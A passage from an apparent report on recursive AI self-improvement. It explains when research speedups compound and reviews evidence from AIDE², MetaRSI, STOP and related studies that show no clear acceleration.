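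#### Faster research and compounding

AI can speed up AI research without causing progress to accelerate. Suppose each improvement takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, because researchers find the easy ideas first. If each improvement also makes research 1.2 times as fast, the next one takes 1.25 times as long, and progress slows down. If each improvement makes research twice as fast, the next one takes 0.75 times as long, and progress speeds up.

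AIDE² supports the first part of this account, since its final agent gets better results from the same research budget. It doesn't show that the gains are large enough to outpace the growing difficulty. The seven accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with no sign of acceleration.

Gains in other systems have shrunk quickly. Chen and colleagues describe a system that improves a model for reading electrocardiograms. Over three rounds, the model gained 13.07, then 3.01, then 0.38 points on seven outside benchmarks, though the gains may have shrunk only because the model had less room to improve.

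To show compounding, researchers would need to repeat the swap test over several generations. Suppose four successive improvers, given the same starting system and budget, added 4, 5, 7 and 10 points. Each improver would then be better than the last by a growing margin. Gains of 4, 5, 5.5 and 5.6 points would also show that the improvers were getting better, but by less each generation.

The matched tests described here don't show such a pattern. The MetaRSI test compares two generations, and the AIDE² test is a tie. STOP covers several rounds, but its gains depend on the language model and are on small puzzles. In their survey *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that a system can keep producing better agents while its ability to make further improvements stays the same.

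STOP, AIDE² and the two coding systems also leave the underlying language model unchanged. A loop that trained a better model each time could improve much further, but every generation would cost far more to test. Srikanth and colleagues kept the model fixed and still judged that the extra runs needed to settle their single comparison would be prohibitively expensive.
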